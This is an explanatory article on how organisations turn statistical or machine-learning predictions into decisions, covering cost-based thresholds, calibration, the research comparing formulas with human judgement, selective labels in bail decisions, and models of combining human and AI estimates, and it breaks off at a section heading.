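# Algorithmic prediction and human judgement in organisational decisions

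## How a prediction becomes a decision

Organisations often have to act before they know the relevant facts. A bank must approve or refuse a card payment without knowing whether the cardholder made it, and an employer must choose among applicants whose work it has never seen. Algorithmic prediction means estimating such facts with a statistical or machine-learning model that draws on records of earlier cases. The estimate is usually a probability or a score. People disagree about whether the organisation should decide by the estimate alone, give it to a person who decides, or not use prediction at all.

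Employers use scores to sort and rank job applicants. Sales and service departments use them to choose which customers to call or offer a discount. A score that predicts what a customer will do is different from uplift, which is the change in the customer's behaviour that the call or discount causes. Managers use forecasts of demand, or of a venture's chances, to help decide what to invest in. Public authorities use predictions to process benefit claims and to choose which people or payments to investigate.

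Surveys count the use of AI in general, so they give only a rough idea of how common this is. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18% of US firms use AI. Of those firms, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 45% in strategy and business development. A firm that uses a text generator to draft advertisements presumably counts towards the 52%, while a firm that has used a simple scoring formula for years may not think of it as AI. Only around one in ten businesses responded to the survey. Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, found modest use of AI among New Jersey employers at every stage of hiring they examined, including support for the decision itself.

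### From past cases to a score

The bank holds records of past payments. Each record contains a set of features (the amount, the country, the hour, the time since the previous purchase) and an outcome that the bank learned later, when the cardholder did or did not dispute the payment as fraud. A fitting procedure searches for the rule that best links the features to the outcomes. In the simplest models, the rule gives each feature a weight, such as one for a foreign merchant and another for a large amount, then adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability. Larger models may have millions of weights, too many for anyone to interpret by reading them. The bank then tests the rule on past payments that it held back from the fitting, because a rule can match the cases it came from and fail on all others. If the rule passes, the bank enters the features of a new payment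 and gets a score, such as 0.07.

A score of 0.07 means that, if the model is sound, about 7 in 100 payments with similar recorded features turn out to be fraudulent. Only those features affect the score, so it doesn't account for what a clerk has just learned from speaking to the cardholder.

Somebody has to choose the outcome that a model predicts, which is called its target variable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts spam filtering, where people roughly agree which messages are spam, with a company that wants a system to find good employees. The company could define a good employee as one who sells the most or one who is never late. If it chooses punctuality, and its poorer staff live further from work and depend on bad transport, the model will rate them lower because of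 their journeys, even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

He also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years. The target variable was whether the earlier selectors had admitted the applicant. Those selectors had apparently favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that preference. It may have been quite accurate at predicting what the selectors would have done. Banks have a milder problem, known as selective labels, because they learn the true outcome only for payments they let through.

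### What the score leaves open

Even if the 0.07 is right, the bank still does not know what to do about a 7% chance of fraud. It also needs what the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call judgement, which is working out what each action is worth in each state of the world. Prediction, in their usage, generates new information from known information. In their notation, a decision-maker picks the action x with the highest average payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state and the average weights each possible state by its probability given the signal s. A better prediction improves these probabilities but adds nothing to the decision-maker's knowledge of u.

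They illustrate this with card fraud. A bank that knew for certain which payments were fraudulent would hardly need judgement, because it would refuse those and approve the rest. An uncertain bank also needs to know how bad it is to refuse a legitimate payment and how bad it is to approve a fraudulent one. Their medical example is a model that gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to operate or take a biopsy depends on the value of the procedure in each of the three cases, which a scan doesn't show.

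Judgement here means deciding how much each outcome matters, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. People still have to make that decision however good the model becomes. Holistic judgement, in which a person combines the facts of a case in their head without a formula, is often a way of reaching the estimate itself, and in those cases it is an alternative to using the model.

### The threshold

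Once the bank has put a cost on each mistake, it can use the probabilities for the case at hand to calculate the expected cost of each decision and choose the lowest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle.

Call fraud the "positive" class, which means only that fraud is what the model looks for. The bank commits a false positive when it blocks an honest payment and a false negative when it lets a fraud through. Write C_FP and C_FN for the costs of these two errors and p for the probability of fraud, and assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank blocks the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Approving costs p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

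(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the bank should block when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In an invented example, blocking an honest payment costs the bank 20, in calls to the help line and lost goodwill, and missing a fraud costs it 180. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 180), or 0.10. At that threshold, blocking and approving cost the same on average, since 0.9 × 20 and 0.1 × 180 both equal 18. The payment that scored 0.07 should go through, because blocking it would cost 18.60 on average and approving it would cost 12.60.

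The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the bank comes to think that wrongly refusing a customer costs it 60, the threshold rises to 60/240, or 0.25. If instead the loss from a missed fraud rises to 380, the threshold falls to 20/400, or 0.05, and the bank should now block the payment that scored 0.07, even though the model and the information about the payment are unchanged. The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing matters less in this example. If each fraud the bank catches costs it 5 to process, catching one saves 175 instead of 180, and the threshold becomes 20/195, just above 0.10.

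The rule that is right most often is not necessarily the best one. For example, 10,000 payments might fall into three groups: 9,000 with a score of 0.002, 800 with a score of 0.04 and 200 with a score of 0.30. If the scores are accurate, the groups contain 18, 32 and 60 frauds. At the original costs of 20 and 180, three possible decision rules give the following results.

| Decision rule | Honest payments blocked | Frauds missed | Correct decisions | Total cost |
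|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block above 0.50 | 0 | 110 | 98.9% | 19,800 |
| Block above 0.10 | 140 | 50 | 98.1% | 11,800 |
| Block above 0.03 | 908 | 18 | 90.7% | 21,400 |

The cheapest rule makes more mistakes than the rule that blocks nothing, and 140 of the 200 payments it blocks are honest. A manager who looked only at accuracy would drop it, and one who looked only at complaints might too. If nobody sets a threshold, the software's default applies. In scikit-learn, a popular software library, the default is 0.5, which the library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". A cut-off of 0.5 is correct when both errors cost the same. In the bank's case, it would allow a payment with a 49% chance of being fraudulent.

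*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) shows how much a decision can depend on the weight given to each kind of error. It studies whether to keep a kidney from a deceased donor on the standard sequence of offers or route it off that sequence. The researchers gave wrongly keeping a kidney on the sequence a weight of 1 and tried weights from 0.1 to 9 for wrongly taking it off. As that second weight rises, the probability needed to keep a kidney on the sequence falls from about 0.91 to 0.10. The paper presents its results for a weight of 0.5, where the threshold is two thirds, so a kidney with a 50% probability leaves the sequence, whereas it would stay at a weight of 2.

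A model can estimate some costs as well as probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues assume, without testing it, that only humans can do judgement, because outside some rudimentary experiments an AI has no way to work out what people value. That assumption is too strong for monetary costs. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) announced work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems where the cost of an error is unknown and varies from case to case, so the analyst has to estimate both costs and probabilities from data. The bank has this kind of problem. If a missed fraud costs it the amount of the payment, the threshold is 0.40 for a payment of 30 and 0.01 for a payment of 1,980, so a single cut-off for all payments is a convenience. The bank could also fit a second model to estimate how many customers close their accounts after a refusal. But records of closed accounts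 can't show how much the bank ought to mind stranding a traveller who stays a customer. Somebody has to decide that, and any threshold the bank uses implies a decision, even if the bank declines to discuss it.

### Calibration

This arithmetic treats a score of 0.10 as a 10% chance. That is correct if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases scoring 0.10 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Many models rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose only 4% of payments scoring 0.12 are fraudulent. The bank's rule blocks them at an average cost of 19.20 each, when approving them would have cost an average of 7.20. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes the general point that fixed cost thresholds depend heavily on accurate probabilities and lose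 their guarantees when a model is overconfident.

Analysts can often correct miscalibrated scores afterwards. One standard method, isotonic regression, replaces each raw score with the frequency of positives observed among cases with similar scores, and never gives a higher raw score a lower probability. Calibrated scores let a bank respond to a change in costs by moving the threshold without changing the model, a property that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls "immensely useful". The same paper notes that if an organisation's costs never change, its scores have to be right only at the cut-off, and elsewhere need only fall on the correct side of it.

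A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If 1.1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a score of 0.011 is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

### Who acts on the score

A threshold links a score to an action, but the organisation must still decide who carries out that action. It can arrange this in four ways. The system may only show the score, as when a fraud analyst sees 0.07 beside the rest of the file and decides what to do. It may recommend an action, displaying "block" or "approve" and waiting for the analyst to confirm. It may decide unless overruled, stopping the payment at once but allowing the analyst to release it. Or it may decide alone, as a spam filter does with most of the messages it catches. An override is a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation, and it is possible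 in every arrangement except the last.

The choice affects when judgement takes place. An analyst who sees only a score weighs the two errors afresh with every payment, and may weigh them differently from day to day. If the system acts alone, someone must set the costs of both errors in advance for every kind of case it will meet. Agrawal and colleagues similarly observe that drawing up any plan requires the decision-maker to have judged the payoffs for each state that might arise. This is feasible for card payments, but much less so where there are many possible states and some have never occurred.

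In practice the arrangements overlap. A system that officially only recommends in effect makes the decision when people have a strong tendency to accept its output without enough checking. This tendency is known as automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people may approve whatever the computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else, and that some follow its advice to reduce their own responsibility.

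In the US government's AI inventory, a system's classification can depend on how an agency describes its role in a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses that agencies listed for 2025, of which Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts 1,818 at the pilot stage or beyond. Agencies marked 445 of the total as "high-impact", a label for systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The previous year's test, which was easier to meet, was whether a system would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, agencies removed the stricter classification from 32, including some that sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those cases, the agencies said the output was not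 the principal basis for a decision. Data-protection law has a separate category for solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement.

Researchers disagree about which arrangement an organisation should choose. Some think a tested formula should make the decision where one exists, because people combine the same facts less consistently and tend to make the results worse when they intervene. Others would give a person the final say, because people know things about a case that the model does not and because somebody has to answer for the result. Still others reject prediction as a basis for certain decisions, however accurate it is, either because the decision is not about the predicted outcome or because people deserve to be judged on their own case rather than on the record of others who resemble them.

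## The case for letting the formula decide

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared predictions by trained people with predictions of the same things by a formula. The formulas generally predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed the next 25 years of research and found nothing to overturn this. He knew of no study in which people had predicted better than a statistical formula when both used the same codable facts, meaning facts that someone can write down as a number or a category.

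Meehl's claim is only about the step of a decision in which existing data are combined into one prediction. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl start from data such as test results, facts about a person's life and interviewers' ratings. People can combine these data by holistic judgement, which psychologists call "clinical", or with an equation, which they call "mechanical combination". The equation can include an interviewer's rating even if the rating is entirely subjective.

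According to Dawes, people are good at the earlier steps of choosing which facts matter, knowing whether each one is a good or a bad sign, and turning a tissue sample into numbers. He cites a study in which expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the codings did predict survival once a regression combined them.

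Facts about an applicant are hard to combine because they come in different units. Dawes imagines two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance-test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Viable applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and have averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so these two differ by about a quarter of the usual range in test scores and two fifths of the usual range in grades. Few selectors know these ranges, and fewer know how well either number predicts success.

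The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to work out.

### The lens model

People who know a job well can still be bad at predicting who will do it well. Psychologists analyse this problem with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues used the model to explain the problem in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013).

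Take an employer with records of 200 past hires. For each one it has some cues (a test score, an interview rating, a score for work history), the overall rating a manager gave at the time, and a measure of how the person later performed. An analyst can fit two regressions to these records. One predicts performance from the cues and yields the weights that the cues deserve. The other predicts the manager's ratings from the same cues and yields the weights that the manager gave them on average. Four correlations then describe the manager, each of which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation:

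- R_e, between actual performance and the performance the cues predict. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- R_s, between the manager's actual ratings and the ratings the manager's average weights imply. It measures consistency.
- G, between the predictions of the two regressions. It measures how close the manager's average weights come to the right ones.
- C, between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the manager's departures from the usual weights pick up something real that the formula misses.

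The correlation between the manager's ratings and later performance, r_a, follows from these:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

If R_e is 0.60, G is 0.90, R_s is 0.70 and C is zero, the manager's ratings correlate 0.38 with performance. A regression fitted to those ratings uses the manager's weights, mistakes included, but applies them the same way to everyone. R_s therefore drops out, and the correlation rises to 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54. The analyst needs no performance data to build this model. The regression with the right weights does better, at 0.60.

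The manager could still predict better than the formula if their departures from the usual weights were informative enough. With these numbers, C would have to exceed about 0.28. Kuncel and colleagues report, from an earlier review of lens-model studies, that C is typically zero or very small, so a manager who gives work history extra weight for one candidate is usually adding error.

Models of judges have repeatedly beaten the judges themselves. In one study that Dawes describes, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality test, and 26 of them did worse than their own models. In the one published exception he knew of, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Another researcher then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and refitted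 the models, and 72% of the new models beat their officers. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) extend the criticism of individual judgement to whole organisations. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. The economist Mullainathan gives the example of criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge varies from day to day. For repeated estimates of a single quantity, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. If a bank's analysts overestimate the loss on a case by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, their average squared error is 100 + 400, or 500. A formula with the same bias has an average squared error of 100, because it gives the same file the same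 answer every time. However, it may be wrong in the same direction about a whole class of people, which is less likely with scattered human errors.

### Equal weights

Dawes wondered whether the judges' weights reflected any expertise. For several prediction tasks, he and Bernard Corrigan set the direction of each cue by common sense and drew the size of its weight at random, 10,000 times per task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. For this they first standardised the cues, expressing each as a distance from its average in standard deviations, because adding raw test scores to raw grade averages would be meaningless.

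The table gives the correlations with the true outcome for four of the tasks.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

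Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, or better. So the models of judges seem to succeed because they are consistent and have the signs right. Equal weights beat both random weights and the judges' weights in all four rows, and beat a fitted regression in three of them.

Equal weights can do well partly because moderate changes in weights barely change a ranking. If X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80, and they correlate more highly if X and Y tend to rise together. Regression also needs a lot of data to find weights better than equal ones, 15 or 20 cases per cue according to Dawes. Equal weights predicted better than regression in the grades study, which had 90 students and ten cues, but regression predicted much better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores.

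In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) score five invented job candidates from 1 to 5 on an ability test, conscientiousness, life history and a structured interview. With equal weights, the totals are 15, 13, 11, 13.5 and 17. If the employer counts the ability test and the interview double, they become 22, 20.5, 16, 19.5 and 25. The fifth candidate gets the job either way, and the only change in the ranking is that the second and fourth candidates swap places. Meijer and colleagues also note that equal weighting can predict worse than one strong cue alone if the other cues are weak and overlap heavily with each other and with the strong one.

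Dawes's best-known formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more. In later samples of 27 and 28 couples, the formula's correlations with happiness were .40 and .81, but the couples in the sample with the higher correlation had rated their happiness after keeping count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that counting first can provoke the crisis it is supposed to measure, and one woman decided to divorce when she saw her totals.

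### How large the advantage is

The broadest count comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000. It covers 136 studies in which the person and the formula had nearly the same information. The formula did notably better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the person did notably better in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

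In slightly more than half of the studies, the formula had no notable advantage in accuracy. Many organisations still have good reason to use one, because it costs less per case than an expert's time and anyone can check it. An organisation that replaces its experts with a formula can reasonably expect predictions that are no worse, but it shouldn't count on better ones.

Kuncel and colleagues looked only at work and education, in 25 samples from 17 studies. To make the comparison fair, they required each study to test both methods against the same outcome, and the formula could never use information that the expert lacked, though the expert often had more. They excluded formulas whose makers had picked the cues after seeing which ones correlated with the outcome. They also allowed for overfitting, the tendency of a formula to do worse on new cases than on its own sample. They estimated how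 well each formula would do with weights refined on ever more data, and how well it would do if an employer reused weights from one sample on new applicants.

| Outcome | Samples | Holistic | Formula, refined weights | Formula, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Student grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
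| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The paper's headline claim, that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, comes from comparing .44 for formulas with .28 for holistic combination. On the stricter estimate of .40 for formulas, the improvement is still 43%. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that an employer that hires 30% of applicants and combines information holistically loses about a quarter of the extra good hires that selection would otherwise bring. For advancement, however, the formula has no advantage on the stricter estimate.

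These results come from limited data. The result for job performance is based on 1,392 people scored by formula and 1,156 judged by experts, the result for training on 188 people, and the experts' figure for other academic outcomes on 161 students. It is more certain that the formula predicts better than how much better it predicts. Before any adjustment for overfitting, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception was a group of 38 graduate students.

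Kuncel and colleagues had too little information to correct for two known distortions, but they argue that correcting would only widen the gap. One distortion is unreliable measurement of performance. Correcting for it raises both correlations in the same proportion, so the difference between them grows but the percentage improvement stays the same. In their illustration, .25 and .30 become .32 and .39.

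The other distortion is range restriction, which arises because an employer has performance records only for people it hired. Their argument is less secure here. If the employer hired largely on the assessors' judgement, everyone with a performance record had a good rating from the assessors, but these people's formula scores may still vary widely. That lowers the assessors' correlation with performance more than the formula's, and a proper correction would narrow the gap. It is unclear how often this happened in the 25 samples.

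### Why formulas remain rare

Few organisations have acted on any of this. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, cite a 1987 survey in which only 2.5% of 163 industrial psychologists combined information purely by formula. About 56% combined it in their heads, and 42% looked at a formula's result and then decided for themselves. In a 2015 survey of 1,197 human-resources staff, 43% said they combined test and interview scores in a "standardised" way, but it is unclear what they meant by that.

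Neumann and colleagues ran two surveys, with 323 respondents, and two focus groups. Many participants still mostly combined information holistically, usually in teams. Their most common reasons were that they had no algorithm to use and that clients or colleagues wouldn't accept one. Some did not turn their impressions into numbers, and some did not believe the research. Over half of the 93 respondents to the first survey came from a group devoted to evidence-based hiring, so employers at large are probably even less keen on algorithms.

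Many respondents also thought that the best decisions come from using both methods. Grove and Meehl had already called this absurd. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school has to follow one prediction or the other, because it can't both admit and reject him.

Dawes thought that experience misleads people about their own skill. Admissions officers see the students they admitted succeed and credit their own judgement for success that came from good teaching. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly serves it carelessly and gets the small tip he expected. A formula's mistakes are easier to see. A veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had outperformed it on that task.

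He also considered it an ethical matter. At a fair in Los Angeles he overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. He replied in print that her grade average recorded three and a half years of her behaviour, and that there was no evidence a half-hour interview would have served her better. He distrusted exceptions for a similar reason. A committee that admits someone with a low score for a special talent rejects someone with a higher score, who might have shown equal talent if anybody had looked.

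That argument is strong when a committee has a fixed number of places to fill and roughly the same kinds of information about every candidate, but weaker when this information varies between candidates.

### What "the same information" leaves out

Dawes's claim covers only cases in which the person and the formula use the same codable facts. This restriction makes the experiment fair, but it also removes the main reason for employing an expert. A manager may know that an applicant's poor sales figures come from a year when the firm had nothing to sell. A formula fitted to sales figures cannot allow for this private information. Meehl conceded that someone who learns that a regular cinemagoer has broken a leg should disregard the formula's forecast that the person will go to the cinema.

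Kuncel and colleagues partly answer this objection. In many of their samples, the experts had more information than the formula and still predicted less well. Meijer and colleagues explain that extra information can do harm, because an impression from an unstructured interview may dilute a valid test score. But the experts in these studies mostly had ordinary assessment information from interviews, exercises and files. The results are therefore a reason to doubt a manager who was charmed by a candidate, but they are much weaker evidence about rare and decisive facts, which might greatly improve a few decisions without noticeably changing an average correlation. Only a record of people's actual overrides can establish how often they have such facts.

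Critics also say that formulas become obsolete as jobs change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the components of managers' work have stayed much the same for decades. They add that changes in how much weight each predictor deserves matter little unless a predictor of good performance starts to predict bad performance, which they say nobody has observed. Their evidence concerns hiring and university admissions, and it would be rash to extend it to a card-fraud model, because fraudsters change their behaviour to defeat it.

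### Outcomes that nobody observes

The comparisons above check predictions against outcomes, but past decisions often leave those outcomes missing. This is the selective-labels problem, which a bank has with the payments it blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses this problem alongside the research from Meehl onwards. When a judge refuses bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) introduce *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* with parole decisions in Pennsylvania, which have the same gap because a prisoner who is refused parole has no chance to reoffend outside.

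Selective labels can make a formula look better than it is. For example, a judge might see many young men with similar records, release the calm ones and jail those who make threats in court. The data would then contain outcomes only for the calm ones, most of whom return for trial. A model fitted to these data, which don't record the threats, would rate every young man with such a record as a good risk and recommend releasing even those the judge had reason to jail.

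Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) worked around part of the problem in New York City, where the law at the time directed judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. They relied on the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others but see similar defendants, because cases reach them more or less by chance.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 comparable cases. The lenient one releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict one releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The researchers rank the 90 people the lenient judge released by the model's prediction, then calculate what would have happened if the court had jailed the ten riskiest. If seven of those ten failed to appear, the other 80 account for 11 failures, compared with 14 under the strict judge at the same release rate. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the model is used only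 to jail people whom a judge had released.

The method cannot show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. To simulate a complete release rule, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes. They began by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, the simulations reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They measured crime mainly by failure to appear in court. If judges had sound reasons that the records omit, the true gains are smaller. Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, takes the result to mean that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

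Evidence that one model predicts well does not show that others do. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables, and US courts have consulted it for over a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI* (2023), its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dawes would probably have expected so many variables to add little accuracy. The finding also counts against any general rule that formulas beat people, so a court or an employer needs evidence about the particular formula it plans to use.

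Language models are hard to place in this debate. Meehl's evidence concerns fixed rules, and the reviews of 2000 and 2013 predate systems that can read an application and write an assessment of it. Although such a system is automated, it lacks the consistency that gives a formula its advantage if its rating of a candidate changes when somebody rewords the instructions or runs it again. Its ratings need testing against outcomes, as a manager's do.

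Accuracy may also fail to settle the decision, even when all the outcomes are known. Two of Dawes's critics objected that correlations don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. He answered that most social choices mean picking the best few from a list, which requires only a good ranking. That is true of a graduate school with 20 places, but a judge deciding on bail and a bank deciding which payments to block have no such quota. They need a threshold, and to set one they must judge how bad each kind of error is.

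They also need to know that the recorded outcome is the one they care about. The Oregon formula predicted what professors would later think of their students, which is easier to record than what the students went on to achieve. Judges may care about violence or racial inequality as well as missed hearings. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) questions the common assumption that training a system to predict facts makes it suited to support judgements about what people deserve, and gives bail and sentencing as examples. A court that adopted the New York model would still have to decide how many missed hearings it must prevent to justify jailing one person who would have come back.

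## The case for leaving a person the final say

Two arguments support giving a person the final say, and people often treat them as one. The first is that the person will improve the decisions because they know things that the formula leaves out. The second is that a decision about someone's life should come from a person who can explain it, reconsider it and answer for it, whether or not this makes it more accurate. Proof that people make predictions worse would refute the first argument but not the second.

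### The broken leg

The best-known example for the accuracy argument is Meehl's own case of a regular cinemagoer who has broken a leg. A sound formula still forecasts a trip to the cinema, because hardly anyone in its data had a broken leg and so it gives the injury no weight.

Adding more features doesn't solve this because, as *The Value of Context* (2024) points out, there are always more facts that might matter. But the paper shows that extra facts are worth little on average when nobody knows in advance how they affect the outcome, even if the person picks the most useful facts to mention and is believed. A broken leg is worth mentioning because everybody knows it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. But if a recruiter notices that a candidate seemed distracted in the lobby, nobody knows what that implies about the candidate's work.

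*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains that someone can predict badly overall and still know something that would improve an algorithm's predictions. Comparisons of average accuracy can't show whether people have such information. Suppose a bank's fraud analyst exaggerates every risk and so predicts far worse than the model. Among payments that the model gives a 7% chance of being fraudulent, she finds a fifth suspicious, and 15% of those turn out to be fraudulent, compared with 5% of the rest. If the bank blocks payments with more than a 10% chance of fraud, it should block the ones she suspects and approve the others, whereas the model's score alone would lead it to approve them all. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore argues that an organisation should ask whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm it could feasibly use, rather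 than whether people beat a particular algorithm on average.

Sceptics reply that broken legs are rare and that people think they see more of them than there are. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 70% of ordinary cases, and that 10 cases in every 1,000 involve a decisive fact that makes its answer wrong. A manager who spots all ten gains ten correct decisions. If she also imagines a decisive fact in 90 ordinary cases, she reverses 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. That loses 36 correct decisions, more than the ten she gained, so the organisation would have done better without her. She breaks even at 25 false alarms, or two and a half for every real broken leg. If the formula were right in 90% of ordinary cases, she would break even at about 12.

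### Counting the same fact twice

Even a person with private information has to combine it with the algorithm's output. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how this can go wrong. In the model, a person and an AI system each have some of the clues about an unknown quantity, and the person sees the AI's estimate before deciding. The "overlap" is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

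For example, a shop manager has to forecast next month's orders. She has two equally reliable clues: last year's sales, which suggest 100, and a phone call from a large customer, which suggests 160. Her best estimate is the average, 130. An AI forecasts 100, using only last year's sales. Its forecast gives her no new information, so it should not change her estimate. If she treats it as a third opinion and averages 100, 160 and 100, she gets 120, because she has counted last year's sales twice. Treating two sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect.

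If the error in each clue has a standard deviation of 30, the manager's average squared error is 450 without the AI and 500 with it, so the AI makes her estimates less accurate.

Now suppose the AI's forecast averages four clues, last year's sales and three that she has never seen. The forecast has an average squared error of 225. If she knows how the AI made it, she can count each of the five clues once and reduce the error to 180. As long as a person has information the AI lacks, here the phone call, and combines the signals correctly, she will always improve on the AI's forecast, however good it is. If she neglects the correlation and counts last year's sales twice, the error is 200, which is still lower than either would achieve alone.

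Amin and colleagues split the effect of the AI's help into two parts. The marginal value of the AI's information is what a perfect user would gain by adding it to what they already know. The behavioural penalty is what the actual user loses by combining the information badly. With the four-clue forecast, the marginal value is 270 and the penalty is 20, so the manager gains 250. With the forecast based only on last year's sales, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is 50, so the manager loses 50.

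Adding a person's judgement to an algorithm's prediction can help a lot even when neither is much use alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one, with no assessment from the other, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

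The automation threshold is the AI strength above which an organisation should use the AI's estimate directly, without passing it through a person who counts shared clues twice. An AI of strength 2 has twice as much information as the person. The table gives some values calculated from the paper's formulas, on the assumption that what everybody knows at the outset carries as much information as the person's own clues.

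| Overlap | Strength at which the AI starts to help the person | Strength above which the AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Any | 2.56 |
| 50% | Any | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.00 |

At 80% overlap, showing the person the AI's estimate is never the best arrangement, and whichever of the two is stronger should decide alone. At 25% overlap, the AI should decide alone only if it has more than two and a half times the person's information.

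Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice in every field if AI systems keep improving and people keep making this mistake. But the threshold exists only because of the mistake, and an organisation could raise it by training people or by showing them only the part of the AI's estimate that they don't already know. The conclusion also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. That is reasonable while the AI draws on the same records, but may not hold if it gains access to, say, recordings of the manager's phone calls. The paper leaves measuring overlap in real jobs to later research, so nobody can yet use the table to choose the right arrangement. People also make other mistakes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a field study of college advisers, cites earlier work in which people relied too much on the algorithm when their own insights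 were more valuable, and too little when they weren't.

### What applicants choose to report

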